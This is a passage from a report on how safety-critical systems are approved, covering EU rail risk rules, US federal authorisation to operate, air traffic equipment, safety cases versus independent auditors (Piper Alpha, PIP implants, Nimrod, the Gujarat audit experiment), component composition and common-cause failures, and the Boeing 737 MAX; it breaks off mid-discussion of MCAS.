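This misses the target. The regulation applies the target to the failure of a "function", but does not specify whether the function is keeping one door locked or all of them. The assessor has to judge whether the proposer's definition is reasonable. The designers could avoid the dispute by halving the rate of false commands, which would reduce the rate for the whole train to 8 × 10⁻⁸.

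A fleet of 100 trains that each run 5,000 hours a year runs 500,000 hours a year in total. At exactly 10⁻⁷ per hour, this failure would occur about once in 20 years. If the proposer had classed the accident as catastrophic, the target would be at most about once in 2,000 years, so the choice of category can matter more than the details of the calculation.

As in aviation, meeting the numerical target is not enough. The proposer must also control design faults through recognised safety and quality processes and record the conditions under which the equipment is safe to install. The targets do not apply to purely mechanical parts, so a worn latch, for example, needs a separate analysis. They also do not set an overall target for a country's railway. A country can set a stricter target through a national rule if this is necessary to maintain its existing level of safety.

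The same door could pass in any of the three ways, but the evidence would be very different. For familiar equipment, codes and reference systems draw on past experience and save a lot of work. They help much less with something new, such as a learned component that detects people on the track, because there may be no recognised code for it and no similar system with a long record. The proposer then has to estimate the risk explicitly, even though failure data are scarcest for new equipment.

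### Who accepts the result

An assessment body checks how the proposer applied the method and the conclusions the proposer reached. The body can be an outside firm or an independent part of the proposer's organisation, and it normally needs accreditation or official recognition. It sends a safety assessment report to the proposer, who decides whether and how to act on it and must justify any disagreement in writing.

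The proposer then signs a declaration that all identified hazards and their risks are "controlled to an acceptable level". When the change needs an authorisation, the national safety authority must accept this declaration, and can demand more checks or analysis only if it can demonstrate a substantial safety risk. Another assessment body that later examines the same system can't challenge the report if the conditions of use are the same and the criteria for accepting risk are equivalent. As with car approvals, a mistake in the first assessment can therefore spread to other countries.

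The hazard record names the organisation responsible for controlling each hazard. Suppose the door manufacturer concludes that safety depends partly on the driver checking a warning light. The manufacturer can't train the operator's drivers, so it asks the operator to take responsibility for controlling that part of the hazard. The hazard counts as controlled only once the operator has evaluated the risk and everyone concerned has agreed on a solution. The operator then keeps the hazard record up to date while the train is in service.

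Many companies find the method difficult in practice. In *CSM Review vision document*, a report for ERA, Michiels and Spanhoff (2025) write that the sector "still struggles" to apply risk-based standards after 20 years of EU legislation meant to encourage them. They recommend clearer rules and better training with concrete examples, but do not propose changing the core process.

In June 2026 the EU's rail committee backed a formal review. According to Transportstyrelsen, ERA will look for a clearer distinction between significant and other changes, and for clearer duties when companies share or transfer risks, for example through maintenance contracts. One country complained that there was no clear legal basis for coordinating and overseeing assessment bodies, and the committee added the role of these bodies to the review. These gaps are serious because the proposer decides whether the full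 method applies, and the assessment body is the main outside check when it does.

### Authorisation to operate a federal computer system

US federal agencies need a different kind of approval, an authorisation to operate, before they can use a computer system. It mainly concerns security and privacy rather than accidents, and the agency grants it to itself. The procedure comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government standards agency. NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations*, in its current edition of December 2018, describes seven steps. A health agency that wants a new system for booking appointments would go through them as follows:

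1. The agency prepares by assigning roles and deciding how it will manage risk.
2. It categorises the system according to the harm that would follow if someone stole, altered or blocked access to its information.
3. It selects controls, which are protective measures such as encryption or staff training, from a NIST catalogue called SP 800-53.
4. It implements the controls and documents how they work.
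5. Assessors test whether the controls work as intended.
6. A senior official decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable and, if so, authorises the system.
7. The agency monitors the system and its controls for as long as it uses them.

The assessors may find, for example, that former employees keep their access for a week after leaving. The official could refuse to authorise the system until the agency fixes the problem, or authorise it and set a deadline for fixing it. An authorised system can therefore have known weaknesses, and the documents should show which ones the official accepted.

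*CA-6 Authorization*, NIST's explanation of the relevant control, describes the decision to authorise a system as an official's explicit acceptance of risk to the agency, individuals, other organisations and the nation. The official must be a federal employee, so an agency can't pass the decision to a contractor. *800-137*, a set of notes on the framework, adds that officials can't authorise systems they own.

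The official usually oversees the system's budget or is responsible for the work that depends on it. Such a person can pay for repairs and weigh the risk against the benefits of the service, but may also be under pressure to get the system running. The patients whose records it holds bear much of the risk and have no part in the decision.

#### Inherited controls

Some controls protect many systems at once. The booking system might run in a data centre with guards and locked doors, and use the same login service as 50 other systems. NIST calls these common controls, and a system that relies on them inherits them. A senior official must authorise the common controls separately. *CA-6*, a NIST control that CSF Tools reproduces online, also requires the official responsible for the booking system to accept the use of these common controls before the system starts operating.

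Separate acceptance matters because a shared control may not suit every system. A password may be enough protection for a canteen menu but not for medical records. Sharing controls saves the agency from assessing the same login service 51 times, but a fault in that service exposes all 51 systems. Sharing also means that officials accept risks based on work their own staff did not do.

An agency can go further and rely on another organisation's work for a whole system. NIST text reproduced by the software company Rise8 describes an authorisation to use, in which the agency accepts the information in an existing authorisation package. FedRAMP, the federal programme for cloud services, works similarly. A provider goes through one security assessment that many agencies can reuse, but each agency still decides whether to use the service for its own purposes.

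#### Monitoring after authorisation

A computer system can become less secure even if nobody changes it, because attackers find new weaknesses. Under earlier NIST guidance, agencies should therefore keep assessing whether controls work, document changes to the system or its surroundings, analyse how those changes affect security, and report the results to the responsible officials. If the monitoring is good enough, an agency can use ongoing authorisation, in which an official regularly reviews the risk using current information instead of waiting for a fixed expiry date.

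This suits software that changes every week, but the official still needs to know which results should lead to action. A count of missing security updates is fairly easy to interpret, whereas a small change in how a model answers questions may be hard to translate into a level of risk.

#### Changes for AI systems in 2025 and 2026

NIST is adapting its catalogue of controls to AI through overlays, which adjust the controls for particular kinds of system. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* (2026) lists five planned uses: generative AI such as chat assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI development. The title follows an executive order of September 2026 that told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".

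NIST published a concept paper in August 2025 and an outline of the predictive-AI overlay in January 2026, but had not listed a full public draft of any overlay by 20 October 2026. The overlays will cover items that ordinary software lacks, such as training data and model weights. They are meant to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. They should help an agency stop someone from tampering with a model, but they are not designed to show that an untampered model gives correct answers.

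In August 2025, FedRAMP announced that it would prioritise AI services for everyday use by federal workers, such as chat assistants. These services could use a new route, 20x, which relies more on automated evidence and less on long written descriptions of controls. Agencies can get AI services sooner this way, but an official must still decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable for a particular task.

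### Equipment for air traffic control

Air traffic control equipment in the EU has fewer layers of approval than a train, but the amount of outside scrutiny varies more. Under the rules before 2023, manufacturers and the organisations that provide air traffic services declared compliance themselves. Regulation (EU) 2023/1768 introduced three kinds of approval, which depend on what the equipment does:

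| Approval | Who issues it | Equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate | EASA | Communication between controllers and pilots, and tools that help controllers keep aircraft apart |
| Declaration of design compliance | A design organisation that EASA has approved | Communication between ground stations, navigation and surveillance, such as radar |
| Statement of compliance | Usually the service provider that will use the equipment | Other supporting equipment, such as systems for weather information |

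The division depends on the equipment's role rather than its technology. A learned component that helps a controller keep two aircraft apart would need EASA's certificate, while a similar component that forecasts wind for a weather display might need only a statement from the service provider. EASA can therefore concentrate on equipment whose failure is most likely to cause a collision. But a component's role can change without any change to the equipment, as it would if controllers began to rely on the wind forecast to space out landing aircraft.

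Before approved equipment goes into the control room, the service provider must assess the change to what EU law calls its functional system, the combination of its equipment, procedures and people. It may find that a certified display works with the existing radar but gives too many alerts for a small night shift. The provider tells its authority about the planned change, and the authority decides, based on the risk, whether to review it before the equipment enters service.

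Neither part of this process was designed for learned components. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for a rulemaking project, lists the regulations on equipment and on service providers among those the agency intends to amend for AI.

### What this adds to a type approval

Suppose two operators buy identical trains. One runs them on a flat line with straight platforms and a guard on every train. The other runs them through snowy mountains, with curved platforms and no crew except the driver. The same type approval covers both operators' trains, but on the mountain line ice may jam the doors, and the driver may not be able to see every door. Because the risk depends on where and how the trains are run, an assessment of the complete system has to include the site and the operator.

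Whole-system authorisation also has to cover interfaces that no single supplier controls. If a train's doors open only on the side where trackside equipment reports a platform, their safety depends on the train, the trackside equipment and the data about each station. The train manufacturer can test how the doors respond to a correct message, but someone else must make sure the message is still correct after builders move a platform.

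Finally, someone must be responsible for the risk that remains. The holder of an aircraft type certificate is responsible for the design, but not for every place and way an airline uses the aircraft. A US authorisation to operate makes one named official responsible for the remaining risk. EU rail law divides responsibility between the proposer, who signs to accept responsibility for the change, and the operator, who manages the hazards in service. Britain's law on self-driving vehicles requires a named company to be responsible for how an authorised vehicle drives.

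A single risk owner is easier to hold to account, while dividing the risk lets each organisation manage the part it understands best. In both arrangements, each owner needs the relevant information and the power to act. An operator that leases a train, for example, needs the door manufacturer's failure reports and the right to take the train out of service.

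## Independent assessment and demonstrated risk management compared

Anyone who accepts responsibility for a risk needs good grounds for believing it is small enough. Those grounds can come from an independent assessor, who checks the system against fixed requirements, or from the applicant, who sets them out in a safety case. Both methods have failed badly. In two of the best-known failures, involving a breast implant and a military aircraft, an independent organisation was responsible for checking the work and gave no warning.

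### How a safety case is built

A safety case contains a claim that the system is acceptably safe, evidence such as test results, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. It also lists the assumptions the argument depends on.

Suppose an adventure park wants to open a zip wire. It claims that the ride is acceptably safe for people who weigh between 30 and 110 kg, in winds of up to 30 km/h. Its staff have found three serious hazards, and they make a smaller claim about each:

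| Smaller claim | Argument | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rider falls from the harness | The harness can hold ten times the heaviest rider's weight, and staff check both buckles | Strength test and training records | Staff check just as carefully on busy days |
| No rider hits the platform too fast | The brake can stop anyone who arrives at up to 45 km/h, and nobody arrives faster | 50 brake tests with dummies | Riders arrive no faster than the dummies did |
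| The cable does not break | The cable is far stronger than the load, and staff would notice wear | Strength calculation and monthly inspections | Rust inside the cable would show on the outside |

The park must also argue that there are no other serious hazards. No test can prove this, so the park has to describe who looked for hazards, how they looked, and which accidents at other zip wires they studied.

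The argument for an oil platform is far longer, and engineers often draw it as a diagram. In *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025), Richard Hawkins of the University of York says the most common way to do this is the Goal Structuring Notation. Rectangles hold the claims, circles hold the evidence, and arrows connect each claim to whatever supports it.

In *Safety Cases for Certification*, Rushby argues that every approval depends on claims, an argument and evidence, but that standards usually specify only the evidence. For example, tests of the most critical aircraft software must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome, and Rushby asks whether this is evidence of good testing or of good requirements. A company that doesn't know what a test is for can't tell whether a different test would do just as well.

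According to *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, the experts who write a standard in effect build a general safety case for a whole class of systems, but they seldom write the argument down. If so, fixed requirements also depend on an argument about risk, which a committee made years earlier without seeing the product that the assessor now has to check.

### How a regulator reviews one

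The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021) includes a step-by-step method for reviewing an argument. The reviewer first checks that they understand the argument, then looks for faults of form, such as a claim with no support. Next, the reviewer checks that the author has explained enough for anyone to judge the argument. After these checks, the reviewer tries to defeat the argument by looking for gaps and contrary evidence.

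At the zip wire, the reviewer might notice that staff did all 50 brake tests on calm days with 80 kg dummies. Heavier riders go faster because air resistance slows them less, and a tailwind adds more speed. The tests therefore don't support the claim about 110 kg riders in a 30 km/h wind, even though the brake worked every time.

Fifty tests are also too few. A brake that fails once in 100 runs has a 60% chance of passing all 50 (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.6), and with 200 riders a day it would fail about twice daily. The park could test heavier dummies and, in the meantime, admit only lighter riders, but it would also need a second brake that works when the first fails. The reviewer might then visit on a busy Saturday to see whether staff check both buckles.

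Offshore regulators in Britain do much the same on a larger scale. The operator must show in a safety case that it has reduced risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", meaning that any further precaution would cost far more than the reduction in risk could justify. The regulator accepts or refuses the safety case. The operator remains responsible after acceptance, and inspectors later go offshore to check whether the crew does what the safety case describes.

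### Piper Alpha and the burden of proof

Hawkins traces the safety case to a series of disasters, including the fire at the Windscale nuclear reactor in 1957 and the explosion at the Flixborough chemical works in 1974. The most influential was the destruction of Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, on 6 July 1988. Workers had removed a safety valve from a pump for maintenance, and the night shift started the pump without knowing this. The resulting leak caught fire, and 167 people died.

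The platform had a system of written permits that should have prevented the mistake, and a government inspector had visited the month before. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, concluded that the inspections had been too superficial to test how the company managed safety. In 1990 he recommended that every operator submit a safety case to the regulator.

Wilkinson, who regulated offshore safety in Britain for ten years after the disaster, explains the reasoning in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*. He points out that even platforms that look alike usually differ in design and equipment, and he thinks rule-makers could never have kept up with changes in technology. Cullen did not want to abolish fixed rules, however. He recommended both kinds of requirement, and Britain and Australia use both.

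The operator also knows much more about the platform than the regulator does. It has the drawings, the maintenance records and a crew who live with the equipment, while an inspector may spend a few days a year on board. Requiring the operator to prove that the platform is safe gives it a reason to investigate unexamined hazards, because they weaken its case. They would not count against the operator if the regulator had to prove that the platform was dangerous. The weakness of this argument is that the operator also has the strongest interest in the platform being found safe.

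The case for requiring developers to demonstrate that they manage risk is strongest when a system is new, because a committee can write a good requirement only after it understands how the system fails. For example, a car's pedestrian detector could pass a fixed test of 10,000 photographs and still miss a child in a costume. A developer who has to argue that the car is safe must at least explain why those photographs are a fair sample of what the car will encounter.

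Fixed requirements can also encourage people to do the minimum. Tracy White, who works in a regulated industry, has seen engineers with a background in certification write safety cases that amount to "it's safe because we did x,y,z", without explaining why those steps were enough. A rule can even make things worse. *Moving From SMS to Safety Case* (Zotov, 2021) describes a sensible-looking regulation on fire-fighting water that did so, because crews would have done much better to concentrate the available water where it mattered.

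### The case for fixed requirements

Fixed requirements make products easier to compare. If ten manufacturers hang the same weight from their climbing harnesses for the same length of time, a buyer can compare the results, but if each writes a safety case instead, they might argue that their harnesses are safe in ten different ways. Fixed requirements are also easier to enforce. If a factory chimney may emit at most 150 mg of dust per cubic metre, a reading of 200 mg is a breach, whereas it is much harder to convince a court that a company's argument was poor.

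Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, is the most prominent critic of safety cases. She advised the US commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, when many people were suggesting that the United States adopt safety cases. She gives her main objections in *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (Leveson, 2014), an email discussion among safety engineers.

One problem is confirmation bias, the tendency to notice whatever supports what one already believes. People who have to argue that a system is safe will look for reasons why it is, and Leveson thinks reviewers suffer from the same bias. A fixed requirement that comes from a past accident applies whether or not the designer takes the hazard seriously.

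Leveson also doubts that regulators can judge so many different kinds of argument. A European regulator told her that the systems in his industry had become too complex for his staff to understand, so they accepted the companies' calculations of probability. When she asked how his staff could know whether the calculations were even reasonable, he had no answer.

Her third objection is that overseeing safety cases takes more staff than checking against fixed rules. By her figures, Britain had about one offshore inspector per rig, and Norway had about 100 specialists for 105 installations. The United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500 installations, or one for every 58. She expected American oversight to become inadequate under a safety case system.

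One reply in the *NYTimes* discussion was that every kind of regulation is open to confirmation bias, because the developer always chooses which evidence to show the regulator. Wilkinson accepts that the bias is a problem and says it is why British and Australian regulators put so much effort into challenging each safety case. He also notes that it is just as hard to prove that following a set of rules will make a platform safe.

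These replies answer the first objection better than the other two. If no competent outsider has time to read a safety case, the public has little more than the company's own word. A government that can't hire enough specialists may do better with simple rules that its inspectors can enforce, but only if somebody already knows what those rules should be.

### Who chooses and pays the assessor

The best evidence on independent assessors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories with a high potential for pollution must hire a private auditor to measure their emissions. State rules required auditors to have technical qualifications and renew their approval every two years. Auditors could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for false reports. Despite these safeguards, factories still chose and paid their own auditors.

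Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with 473 factories. They left about half under the old system and made four changes for the rest:

- They assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Factories under the old system paid about 24,000 on average, which was less than an honest audit usually cost.
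- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the engineers' earned more.

The researchers also sent engineers to repeat readings at factories under the old system, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported dust above the legal limit at only 7% of these factories, but the engineers found it at 59%. The auditors had reported dust just below the limit at 73% of the factories, compared with 19% in the engineers' readings. Many auditors had apparently made up a figure that would pass without attracting attention.

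Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system reduced false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems simultaneously and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from using more honest auditors. Factories' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest factories polluted less. Those factories faced the greatest risk from an accurate report, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

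The random assignment makes this unusually strong evidence that the same assessor can behave differently when someone else chooses and pays them. The researchers introduced the four changes together, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. Duflo and colleagues also warn that the results may not apply to other industries or countries. European notified bodies work under closer supervision than Gujarat's auditors did, but they also compete for the manufacturers who pay them. Gujarat's auditors only had to measure a quantity and compare it with a number, which leaves far less room for generous interpretation than judging a complex design does.

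### Thirteen inspections at PIP

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold almost a million silicone breast implants worldwide between 2001 and 2010. To save money, it filled many of them with a cheap gel instead of the approved one. Its notified body was part of the German company TÜV Rheinland. According to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP défectueuses*, TÜV inspected PIP thirteen times between October 1997 and January 2010 and found no breach of the rules. French health inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010. An estimated 400,000 people were victims, most of them in Latin America.

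TÜV had approved PIP's quality system and examined a file on the design, an arrangement close to module H1 of the EU's current conformity assessment procedures. TÜV was not required to test finished implants. TÜV Rheinland says in *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) that PIP systematically hid the evidence and that TÜV was a victim. The criminal courts agreed that PIP had defrauded TÜV.

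However, PIP had not falsified its records of how much approved gel it bought. According to *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a judgment of the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, PIP bought none in 2004 but made about 20,000 implants, as many as in the previous three years together. TÜV's auditors had checked the purchasing department. The lower court had concluded that the mismatch between purchases and production justified an unannounced visit, which would certainly have exposed the fraud, because employees hid the cheap gel only when they knew an audit was coming. Auditors could also have asked the supplier how much gel it had delivered.

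French courts took years to settle whether TÜV was at fault:

- In 2013 a court found TÜV liable. An appeal court cleared it two years later, and hundreds of women faced having to repay their damages, as Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015) reported.
- In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a notified body has no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. It must take all necessary steps, though, once there are signs that a device may not comply.
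- In February 2021 an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence found TÜV liable in another set of claims. The Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021) announced that it had admitted 13,456 claimants and turned away 6,205, whose documents did not establish that they had the model TÜV certified. DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) put the award at €3,000 each, which comes to about €40 million.
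- In May 2023 the Cour de cassation confirmed that TÜV had failed in its duties, but quashed much of the rest. The Aix court had linked TÜV's failings to implants made since April 2001, although the fraud began only in late 2002 and the mismatch in the records dated from 2004. A court in Lyon had to reconsider the compensation.

The highest court ruled twice more on certifiers' liability in PIP cases in 2024, according to *Product Liability and Safety 2025* (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac, 2025).

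The case shows the risk of assessments that mainly examine procedures. TÜV's auditors read documents that PIP had prepared, on dates that PIP knew in advance, and such a check works only if the company is honest. The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices introduced compulsory unannounced audits. The courts were also slow, and an assessor that might have to pay damages ten years later has a fairly weak incentive to inspect more carefully today.

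### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 an RAF Nimrod, a large surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave (2017), the lawyer who investigated the loss, wrote in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that leaking fuel had caught fire on an exposed hot pipe.

The defence company BAE Systems drew up the aircraft's safety case with a Ministry of Defence team, and QinetiQ, another defence company, acted as independent adviser. In *The Nimrod Review*, Haddon-Cave (2009) called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". It had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books.

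Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces the main criticisms. BAE had left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". One hazard with both labels was a fire around the hot pipe. At meetings in 2004, BAE gave the ministry's team and QinetiQ the impression that it had finished the work properly. QinetiQ supported sign-off without properly checking the work. A reviewer who had only counted the open hazards would have seen that something was wrong.

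Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. This is the confirmation bias that worries Leveson, since the people involved were documenting a conclusion they had already reached. According to a later chapter of *The Nimrod Review*, the ministry's logistics organisation was also distracted from safety by a target of cutting costs by 20% in five years and by other changes.

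Haddon-Cave still saw value in safety cases. He concluded, in a passage that appears in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, that a careful one would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. He recommended making them shorter, easier to understand and "home-grown". Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* lists these among six principles. But the Nimrod case shows how easily unfinished work can be hidden in a large document, which is harder to do with a test that a product must pass or fail.

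### Does demonstrating risk management reduce harm?

No experiment like the one in Gujarat has tested safety cases. The closest large study looked at management-based regulation, which requires a company to examine its own processes and set its own goals and procedures for reducing risk. The government dictates neither the methods nor the result. Fourteen US states adopted such rules for toxic chemicals.

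Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, compared factories in those states with factories elsewhere, using data on about 31,000 plants. Factories under the rules cut their releases of toxic chemicals by more, and were more likely to change their processes to produce less waste. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* used the different dates on which states adopted pollution-prevention programmes to study their effects, and also found strong evidence that such programmes can affect pollution.

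These results suggest that requiring a company to study its own risks can change what it does, even if nobody tells it what to change. But the states chose whether to adopt the rules, so those that did may have differed from the rest in other ways. Factories also reported their own releases, and after Gujarat it is hard to fully trust such figures. The rules may also affect rare disasters differently from routine pollution, since a factory can measure its waste every year and see whether a new procedure has worked.

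Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work on safety cases at the University of York, admit that there is little empirical evidence of what benefits safety cases deliver. Wilkinson cites a 2003 literature review that the consultancy Vectra wrote for the British regulator, though its evidence is mostly of what people in the industry believed. The review found good support for the view that safety cases help companies identify and control hazards. In some companies, writing one was the first time anybody had thought about the operation so systematically. Views on whether safety cases improved safety culture were mixed, and some companies questioned the cost.

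Zotov goes further and says the recurring major accidents in the North Sea stopped once operators had to produce safety cases. That is encouraging, but the comparison has no control group, and offshore safety also got a new regulator after Piper Alpha. Disasters are also rare enough for luck to play a part. If one happened every 20 years on average, there would be a 22% chance of none in 30 years.

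Leveson's comparisons have similar weaknesses. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson replies that she gave no source and that North Sea data do not support the claim. Leveson also cites the excellent records of civil aviation and the US Navy's submarine safety programme, neither of which uses safety cases. But the navy is a single organisation running a few classes of similar submarines, as Wilkinson notes, while many companies run oil platforms that are nearly all different. Airliners are closer to the submarines in this respect, since airlines fly thousands of aircraft of the same type and investigators can turn each accident into a new rule.

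### Why many regimes combine the two

Fixed requirements work well for products like these, where many similar units have been in use long enough for people to learn how they fail. The important properties must also be measurable, and the assessor must be able to report a failure without losing the customer. Risk demonstration suits a system that is new or one of a kind, but it depends more on the people involved. The applicant has to start early enough to change the design, and the reviewer needs the knowledge, the time and the power to refuse.

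Most of the serious failures above involved weak checking, under both methods. That is a good reason to have the applicant write the argument and an independent party challenge it, with fixed requirements as a minimum for well-understood hazards. The UN's rules for automated driving work roughly this way, and so does the railway method, except that the railway method lets the company proposing the change reject the assessor's findings.

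Leveson's worry about bias suggests asking the reviewer to try to show how the system could kill someone, rather than to judge whether the argument is convincing. At the zip wire, the reviewer would consider the heaviest rider, the strongest wind and the most tired member of staff.

The pollution-audit experiment in Gujarat suggests a way to choose and pay this reviewer. The authority could assign reviewers, pay them from a fund that all applicants contribute to, and have a second team repeat a sample of their work. Paying a bonus for each fault found would probably backfire, because reviewers would report trivial ones. A second opinion on an argument is harder to interpret than a second measurement of a chimney's emissions, but the second team could still check simpler things, such as whether the reviewer read the whole document, visited the site and followed up every hazard still marked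 as open.

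## Why approved components do not make an approved system

A reviewer can carefully check every part of a system against a specification or safety case and still miss a danger that arises only when the parts work together. Engineers call this the problem of composition. Similarly, two drugs can each be safe at the approved dose and still harm a patient who takes both.

Suppose a nursery school has a motorised gate with a light beam across the gateway, 60 cm above the ground. The sensor reports anything that blocks the beam, as specified. The controller closes the gate once the beam has been clear for five seconds, and the motor applies the specified force. No part has failed, but the gate can still crush a toddler who crawls under the beam. The controller's designers assumed that a clear beam meant a clear gateway, and no supplier was responsible for checking this.

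### Analysing a control loop

Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer, developed systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to find such problems. Older methods mostly start from a part that breaks and trace the effects. STPA treats an accident as a loss of control, so it also covers accidents in which every part works.

For the gate, the analysts start with the loss they want to prevent, an injured child, and the hazard that could lead to it, a gate that closes while someone is in the way. They then draw the control loop: the controller gives orders to the motor, the motor moves the gate, and the sensor reports back to the controller. Next they ask how each order could be unsafe, using four standard prompts:

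| Prompt | Example at the gate |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give an order that is needed | It does not reverse the gate when a child walks into its path |
| It gives an order that is dangerous | It closes the gate on a toddler under the beam |
| It gives an order too early or too late | It closes the gate before the last child in a line is through |
| An order ends too soon or lasts too long | It reverses the gate too briefly to free a trapped child |

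Finally, the analysts look for the reasons. The controller might close the gate on a toddler because the beam is too high, or because low sun shines into the sensor and hides the blockage. Each reason leads to a requirement, such as a second beam at 15 cm. Some requirements apply to people, because teachers who trust the gate may stop watching it.

STPA produces a list of scenarios rather than a probability, and no test can show that the list is complete. Engineers who also need a failure rate must calculate it separately, and interactions between parts complicate that calculation too.

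### When two channels fail together

Suppose a machine has two channels that can each stop it in an emergency, and each fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed. If the failures are independent, the chance that both channels fail together is:

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001, or once in a million

Now suppose that 5% of each channel's failures have a cause that disables both, such as a flood in the cabinet that houses them. Engineers call this share the beta factor. The shared causes contribute 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005. The other failures, 0.00095 for each channel, still have to coincide by chance:

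0.00005 + 0.00095² ≈ 0.000051

The machine now fails to stop about 51 times in a million, which is about 51 times worse, and shared causes account for nearly all of these failures. If the same flood disabled a third channel too, adding that channel would only lower the figure to 50 in a million, whereas three independent channels would fail together once in a billion. Moving one channel to another cabinet would help far more.

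Learned components are likely to fail in the same situations because developers often train them on similar data. Two companies might build pedestrian detectors separately but buy the same street photographs, or pay the same firm to label them. Even if each collects its own photographs, both sets will probably contain few people in wheelchairs or carnival costumes, because such people are rare on most streets.

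Even in conventional software, programs written separately can fail together. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which 27 programmers worked separately from the same specification. In a million tests, several programs failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent, because different programmers had found the same parts of the problem hard.

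Researchers have since found similar patterns in learned models. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) found that image-recognition networks of different designs made very similar errors, while people and networks agreed only slightly more than chance would predict on which images were hard. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 language models and found that, on one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four options, two wrong answers picked at random would match a third of the time.

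These results don't include a beta factor for pedestrian detectors, but they suggest that 5% is too low. With a beta factor of 30%, the two channels in the example would fail together about 300 times in a million. A developer who wants credit for two detectors should run both on the same scenes and count how often they miss the same person. Combining a camera with a radar should help, since darkness affects only the camera, but the two may still share a power supply or a program that merges their results.

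### How combinations multiply

Testing the assembled system can reveal problems that nobody predicted, but suppliers update their parts at different times, so there can be too many configurations to test. A system with six components, each in three versions, has 3⁶ = 729 possible configurations. Testing them all at two days each would take four years. A seventh component with three versions would raise the number to 2,187.

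Testers can save time by choosing configurations that together include every pair of component versions at least once. About a dozen well-chosen configurations can cover all 135 pairs. This finds most problems between two components but can miss a problem that occurs only with a particular combination of three. A maker can also approve a few fixed configurations and forbid the rest, provided it controls when suppliers' updates reach the product.

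### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor caused flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to push the nose down repeatedly. MCAS had no learned components and did what Boeing had designed it to do. The sensor did fail, but an airliner is supposed to survive the failure of one sensor.

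#### How MCAS gained authority

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing mounted them further forward and higher to keep them clear of the ground. This changed how the aeroplane handled at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. According to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, published by its Democratic majority in 2020, in one high-speed test turn the force on the pilot's control column did not build up as smoothly as the rules require. Boeing considered adding small metal vanes to the wings but chose software, called MCAS, instead. When the angle of attack was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, an adjustable surface on the tail, to lower the nose.

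Boeing originally told the FAA that MCAS could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees, out of a physical maximum of just under 5 degrees, as Gates, Miletich and colleagues reported in the Seattle Times. In 2016, after flight tests, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. If a pilot corrected the movement with the trim switches and the angle-of-attack sensor still showed a high angle, MCAS acted again after five seconds. Two activations without enough correction could therefore move the stabiliser to its nose-down limit. The aeroplane had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

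AVweb's *FAA Oversight Of MAX MCAS Changes Questioned* quotes an FAA spokesman as saying that the MCAS change did not trigger another safety assessment because it did not affect "the most critical phase of flight", which the agency considered to be high-speed cruise. That reasoning compares single activations at different speeds and doesn't cover repeated activations near the ground, where pilots have little height to recover.

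#### What Boeing assumed about pilots

Boeing classed an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below "catastrophic". KNKT, Indonesia's transport accident investigation agency, found that because of this rating, Boeing did not have to carry out the detailed failure analyses that would have shown that one bad sensor could trigger MCAS. The rating also meant that Boeing did not have to use both sensors.

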